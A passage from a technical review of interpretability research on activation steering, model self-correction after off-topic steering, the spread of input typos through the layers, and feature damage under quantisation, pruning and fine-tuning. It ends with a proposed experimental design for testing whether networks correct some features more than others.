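Patrawala and colleagues suggest that TLCM might be one reason steering (adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour) often requires very large vectors. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a more visible kind of resistance. They asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and pushed the activations along an unrelated SAE latent at every generated token. They adjusted the strength for each latent so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the attempts and looked for explicit restarts such as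 "wait, that's not right".

Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all steered answers. Four smaller models stayed below 1 percent. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. In one case, the model was steered towards body positions and began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an answer that scored 75, although a stray reference to optics remained.

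To find latents involved in these restarts, the researchers compared correct question-answer pairs with shuffled ones and found 26 latents that responded differently to the two. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, a fall of 25 percent, while removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The effect was at least as large on 20 questions not used to choose the latents. The 26 latents therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. Only about half were more active on off-topic text, so they are not simply off-topic detectors.

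The text is the main trigger for a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The model can therefore identify the problem from its own text, without detecting any disturbance in its activations.

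Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. The study compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes. Text with no helpful beginning scored 8.7, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Text that followed an on-topic passage, written without steering and as long as the model's own corrected passage, scored 30.4. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half might come from internal resistance, but also from the wording of the correction, which could remind the model of the question more strongly than an ordinary passage does. Selection may also contribute, because the study counted an episode only if the answer improved. The 54.5 therefore comes from text that had already succeeded, whereas the other two scores come from new text.

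This is correction across generated tokens. The model writes a bad sentence, attends to it while generating the next tokens, and writes a better one. Correction within one forward pass would have to shrink the added direction between the steered layer and the output at the same token. The relevance scores don't measure that, and a model could leave the steering vector at full strength at every token and still apologise and start again. The behaviour also isn't specific to one feature, since Llama-3.3-70B restarted after steering along many unrelated latents. With contrastive directions derived from Wikipedia, it restarted and improved its answer in 3.6 percent of cases, close to the 3.8 percent with latents.

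### Typos and misread characters

Errors in the input are closer to what a model encounters in ordinary use. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, added simulated errors to school mathematics problems, including typos, wrong capital letters, homophones (words that sound alike) and mistakes typical of optical character recognition (OCR) software, which reads scanned text. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all token positions and measured the divergence between the clean and damaged versions as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The recovery rate is the percentage of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer.

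| Error | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| OCR | 60.0 | 35.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Capital letters | 47.5 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Homophones | 56.5 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 39.8 |

The divergence shrank in Phi and Gemma. In the other three models, it grew towards the output, except with homophones. In Llama-3-8B, it was on average 5.3 times as large in the deepest third of the layers as in the shallowest third. By the paper's formula, growth should give negative recovery rates, so the zeros in the table probably reflect a lower limit of zero. The growth was stronger in larger models. The same ratio was 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

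Divergence can shrink without any correction. For small angles, 1 minus the cosine is proportional to the square of the angle, so a 60 percent recovery means the angle has fallen by 37 percent. The layers would produce the same fall if they made the stream 1.6 times as long by adding the same content to both versions.

Growing divergence doesn't mean that the model fails either, since an error can evidently take up a larger part of the final activation in one model than in another and still do less harm to the answer. With three further kinds of misspelling, the final activations for clean and misspelled text were 21 to 26 degrees apart in Llama-3-8B and only 10 to 12 degrees apart in Phi-3.5. Llama kept 87 to 90 percent of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi kept only 60 to 72 percent.

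Labiosa and colleagues restored the clean activation at a single layer and rescued the most failed answers when that layer was early in the network. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring generally helped most at the layers with the least divergence. So the large differences in late layers are probably more a consequence of earlier damage than its cause.

Typos are also a poor substitute for the small disturbances in plateau experiments. A misspelled word often splits into different tokens, which replaces the activations at those positions instead of changing them slightly. This may be why larger models can have both sharper plateaus and more divergence from typos. A network that makes sharper distinctions will also separate two inputs further once they fall on different sides of a boundary. A fair test of correction would divide the divergence at each layer by the distance between two different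 problems at that layer, and check whether the features that the typo disturbed return to the values they have without the typo.

Of the five model families, only Gemma has both a shrinking divergence and TLCM, in which neighbouring layers oppose each other. Phi-3.5 had some of the highest recovery rates, but Patrawala and colleagues found no TLCM in the Phi family. Llama, Mistral and Qwen have TLCM, but the divergence caused by typos grew in them. The studies used slightly different versions of the models, and five models are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing here suggests that TLCM removes errors in the input text.

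## Whether some features are protected more than others

None of the repair studies compares how well a network restores one feature with how well it restores another. The plateau experiments don't either, because they test whether features as a class differ from other directions. If a network corrected errors in the feature for French but not in the feature for past tense, an average over many features would hide the difference.

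The superellipse exponent can't be used to tell whether some features are protected more than others, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divide each component of a push by the angle at which that direction alone ends the plateau. Two directions that both end it at 10 degrees can therefore have the same exponent as two that end it at 10 and 40 degrees. Each exponent also describes a pair of features rather than a single one. Averaging it over all pairs that include French would show how far the network favours French over mixtures of French with other features, but not how much of an error in French the network removes.

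This division cancels large differences between directions. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive direction had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive one. Small divergences grow roughly with the square of the change, so the underlying difference may be closer to eightfold. But a direction could have a weak effect because the network makes little use of it, just as easily as because the network corrects errors in it well.

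### Why a network might treat features unequally

Experiments with toy networks give a reason to expect differences. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They multiplied each feature's squared error by an importance weight and varied how often the features were active. In the simplest case, the network had one dimension for two features, and the second feature was between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on importance and frequency, the network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two as opposite directions. Opposite features cancel when both are active, but if each is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. The network switched abruptly between these solutions as importance and frequency changed.

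In larger networks, features can have other fractions of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues define the share of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the vector that represents the feature and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The denominator measures how far all the features, including i itself, extend along that direction. A feature with its own dimension has a share of 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each of five features arranged in a regular pentagon has 2/5.

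When one feature in such a pentagon was active more often than the rest, the others moved away from it. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active neighbour causes a false reading of 0.31, compared with 0.17 if they were 80 degrees apart. A feature that was active much less often than the rest was no longer represented. Superposition also made whole networks more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful input changes.

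A frequent or important feature can thus end up with less interference, though the network may not correct it any better.

Frequency could also affect the correction itself. If interference adds or subtracts 0.2 equally often, the ReLU described earlier, with a weight of 1.25 and a bias of −0.25, has a lower average squared error than a plain ReLU when the feature is absent (0 instead of 0.02) but a higher one when it is present (0.0625 instead of 0.04). It therefore lowers the overall average only if the feature is present on fewer than about 47 percent of inputs. A network with a separate bias for each feature should suppress noise in rare features but not in very common ones. Importance doesn't affect this choice because it multiplies both errors equally, though it could matter when features compete for the same neurons.

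### Features in compressed and retrained models

Engineers often shrink a language model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Both introduce small errors throughout the network. In 2026, several researchers measured how these errors affect individual features.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the original and quantised versions of two models on the same text and applied the same sparse autoencoder to both versions. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

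| Bits per weight | Latents surviving in Pythia-70M | Latents surviving in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

At six bits, the best single predictor of whether a latent survived was its peak strength in the original model. In Gemma, 5 percent of the latents in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 92 percent in the highest quarter.

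Equal noise in every latent would produce the same pattern. If a latent's strength has a standard deviation of σ and quantisation adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of ν, the correlation between its strength before and after quantisation is 1/√(1 + ν²/σ²). With ν = 0.3, a latent with σ = 1 has a correlation of 0.96 and survives, while one with σ = 0.5 has a correlation of 0.86 and does not, even though the network has corrected neither. Duan also explains the result by signal strength. When pruning harmed the predictions about as much as six-bit quantisation did, it damaged nearly the same latents, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of damage scores. This fits the signal-strength explanation, but it would also fit a network that corrects some features better than others.

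In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained separate autoencoders on the original and pruned versions of three small models and looked for latents with closely matching directions. After they removed the smallest 30 percent of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of latents still had a match, but only 15 percent of the most frequent fifth did. Rarer latents had matches more often in nearly all 17 conditions.

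The way the autoencoders were trained may explain this more simply. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting weights, fewer than 4 percent of the latents matched. Yet 52 percent matched between the original Gemma and the pruned one, even though pruning can only make the models less alike. Those two autoencoders probably started from the same random weights. A latent that is rarely active receives few training updates, so it may stay near its starting weights whatever pruning does to the model. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights would show whether this is the cause. Duan used a fixed autoencoder, which avoids this problem, and also found that frequent latents were more vulnerable, so the pattern may still be real.

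Borobia and colleagues also deleted latents one at a time to test whether the latents that survived matter more to the model. In the original Gemma 3, deleting a latent changed the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the hundred best-matched latents and 0.696 for the hundred worst-matched. But the procedure also replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed 37 percent of the variance, so I would expect the two numbers to be nearly equal whatever the latents do.

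 If the undisturbed run used the original activation, most of the measured change comes from that replacement, which is the same for both groups.

Directions for whole concepts appear more robust than latents. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed contrastive directions for sentiment and reasoning length separately at each precision. Cosine similarity with the full-precision directions was 0.989 to 0.998 at eight bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at four. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), switching a 32-billion-parameter model to eight bits changed a steering effect only from 4.9 to 4.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. But a contrastive direction is an average, and averaging over 100 prompt pairs reduces random errors to a tenth of their size, so the direction can stay the same while the feature's value on any single prompt becomes much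 noisier.

Fine-tuning provides even weaker evidence, because it is meant to change some features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for activations but 0.56 for their SAE latents. A large component that every activation shares could explain the gap. If that component makes up 91 percent of the squared length and doesn't change, a similarity of 0.56 in the rest gives 0.96 overall. Similarity between whole activations is therefore a poor measure of how much individual features changed.

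The choice of measure can also affect which parts of a model look fragile. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), one measure of feature damage in Gemma was clearest at a middle layer, another was generally larger at deeper layers, and a third changed sign between generations of training. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a feature's drift as the average size of its change from the base model. By that measure, a feature with large values can drift further than one with small values even if both have the same relative error.

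### Why raw thresholds mislead

Plateau experiments have the same problem of scale. Suppose the plateau for feature A ends at a rotation of 10 degrees, and A's valid values are 12 degrees apart. For feature B, the plateau ends at 20 degrees, and the valid values are 40 degrees apart. B tolerates twice the rotation, but A tolerates a larger share of the gap between its valid values (83 percent, compared with 50 percent for B).

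Even the percentages can mislead if the experimenter starts from only one valid value. Suppose each feature has a single boundary between absent and present, and both measurements started from absent. A's boundary is then 10 degrees from absent but only 2 degrees from present, so when A is present, an error of 17 percent of the gap is enough to push it across the boundary. B can withstand errors of up to 50 percent from either side, as we would expect from a network that rounds to the nearest valid value, so A looks better protected than B only when A is absent.

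### Choosing features and matching disturbances

A test for unequal correction should use features chosen without looking at the network's sensitivity to them. This excludes MELBO directions and directions found by searching for a high exponent, but contrastive directions would be suitable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses 25 two-way concepts with consistent templates and about 22 examples per class, which would give 300 pairs of features to compare. Half of the examples could supply the directions and valid values, and the other half could test them. Without this split, the experimenter might pick the features that happened to look most and least robust, and mistake chance for a difference in correction.

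Each feature's readings on real text should also form two clusters, one for when the feature is absent and one for when it is present. If the readings are spread evenly between those extremes, there are no valid values for error correction to restore.

The experimenter then shifts each feature by the same fractions of its own gap, such as 10, 20 and 30 percent, upwards from absent and downwards from present, so that a wide gap isn't mistaken for strong correction. Shifts in the two directions can have very different effects. When Bhandari and Wade steered models towards longer reasoning, its length increased gradually, but steering towards shorter reasoning cut the length by only 12 to 30 percent before the models failed abruptly.

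A and B should also match in variance and frequency. Otherwise, A might recover better because it has a stronger signal or appears more often in the training text.

The perturbations being compared should also have the same downstream gain, meaning later layers respond equally strongly to them. Starting with perturbations of equal length doesn't ensure this. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rotated or rescaled activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, moving them by a distance of 5 in both cases. By the last layer, the rotated activations were 124 away from the undisturbed ones, while the rescaled activations were 39 away.

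*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures gain by adding random vectors with 1 percent of the activation's length and dividing the change in the output scores by the length of the added vector. If the same small push were made along a feature's own direction, the gain would be low for exactly those features that the network corrects well. Matching features A and B on this gain would therefore remove the difference that the test is meant to detect. It would be better to match them on the later response when each feature is switched completely from absent to present. If A still recovers better than B, a difference in how strongly the network reads the two features is unlikely to be the reason.

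The network might also return whole activations to typical values without treating features separately. To test this, the experimenter can disturb features A and B in the same run. If the network does return whole activations, the relative error of both features should fall, provided the two disturbances are equally unusual for that text.

### Following the error through the layers

The experimenter then tracks each feature's relative error from layer to layer, using the undisturbed run as the reference. The following numbers are again invented. Both raw errors shrink, but the network corrects only A.

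| Layer | A: error | A: gap | A: relative error | B: error | B: gap | B: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The experimenter should fit a read-off to real text at every layer, because the network may write a clean copy of the feature in a new direction. The read-off should be linear, because one with its own threshold would hide errors that are still in the stream. The experimenter should also track the original direction, which would show whether the network removed the faulty copy. Tracking relative error in this way rules out simple shrinkage as the explanation for a smaller error.

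Information from earlier tokens could also make a feature appear to recover. Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a latent activates, later activations remain aligned with its direction for a time that varies widely between latents. If the experimenter disturbs a long-lasting feature at one token, attention might restore its value from an earlier token. The feature would then recover through a backup like those in GPT-2 small, without rounding. Disturbing the feature at every position that carries it would remove this source.

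The same prompts also give contrastive directions in an untrained network or one with shuffled weights. If A recovers better than B in these networks too, the cause must be the architecture or the prompts, since the networks have not learned to correct anything.

Another control is to freeze the nonlinearities as in the tests on GPT-2 Large, but in every part of the network. The experimenter keeps each neuron's slope, each attention weight and each LayerNorm factor at its undisturbed value, then measures the error and the gap in this frozen version. The layers then respond linearly, so they can still filter out errors outside the directions they read, but they can't round a feature to its nearest valid value. If A's advantage remains, linear filtering is enough to explain it.

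### Finding what writes the correction

The experimenter can divide the change in A's reading into contributions from individual attention heads and groups of neurons, because every layer adds its output to the stream. A correcting component should oppose errors of either sign, for example by writing −0.15 after an error of +0.2 and +0.15 after an error of −0.2. Its contribution should not change when A switches completely from one valid value to the other. This last condition excludes a component that erases a fixed share of whatever it reads, as some layers with TLCM appear to do. If no component opposes the error, the relative error may have fallen because the gap grew.

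To test whether the component causes the recovery, the experimenter can hold its output at the undisturbed value while the error passes through the rest of the network. In a second version of the test, the experimenter permanently replaces the component's output with an average over many texts, then checks that the model still predicts undisturbed text about as well as before. If its predictions get much worse, the loss of recovery may be due to general damage to the model.

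This comparison works only if B normally recovers to some extent, because removing the component can't worsen a recovery that doesn't happen. Suppose both relative errors start at 0.20, and that A normally falls to 0.04 and B to 0.10. If A falls only to 0.12 without the component while B still falls to 0.10, the component helps A in particular, and a correction mechanism that serves all features equally can't explain the result. Finding a second component whose removal harms only B's recovery would also rule out the possibility that A's recovery is just easier to disrupt.

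A negative result would be harder to interpret, because other components may take over when one is missing, as the studies of self-repair found, and the correction may be spread over many components. When Vardhan and Teja restored the undisturbed attention patterns after a rotation, they reversed only 28 percent of the damage to the model's predictions.

Vaintrob's denoiser would be a good first test of the procedure because its features are known. An experimenter could make half the features ten times as frequent, or penalise errors in them ten times as heavily, and check whether the test detects any resulting difference in correction. In the original denoiser, the test should find only small, accidental differences.
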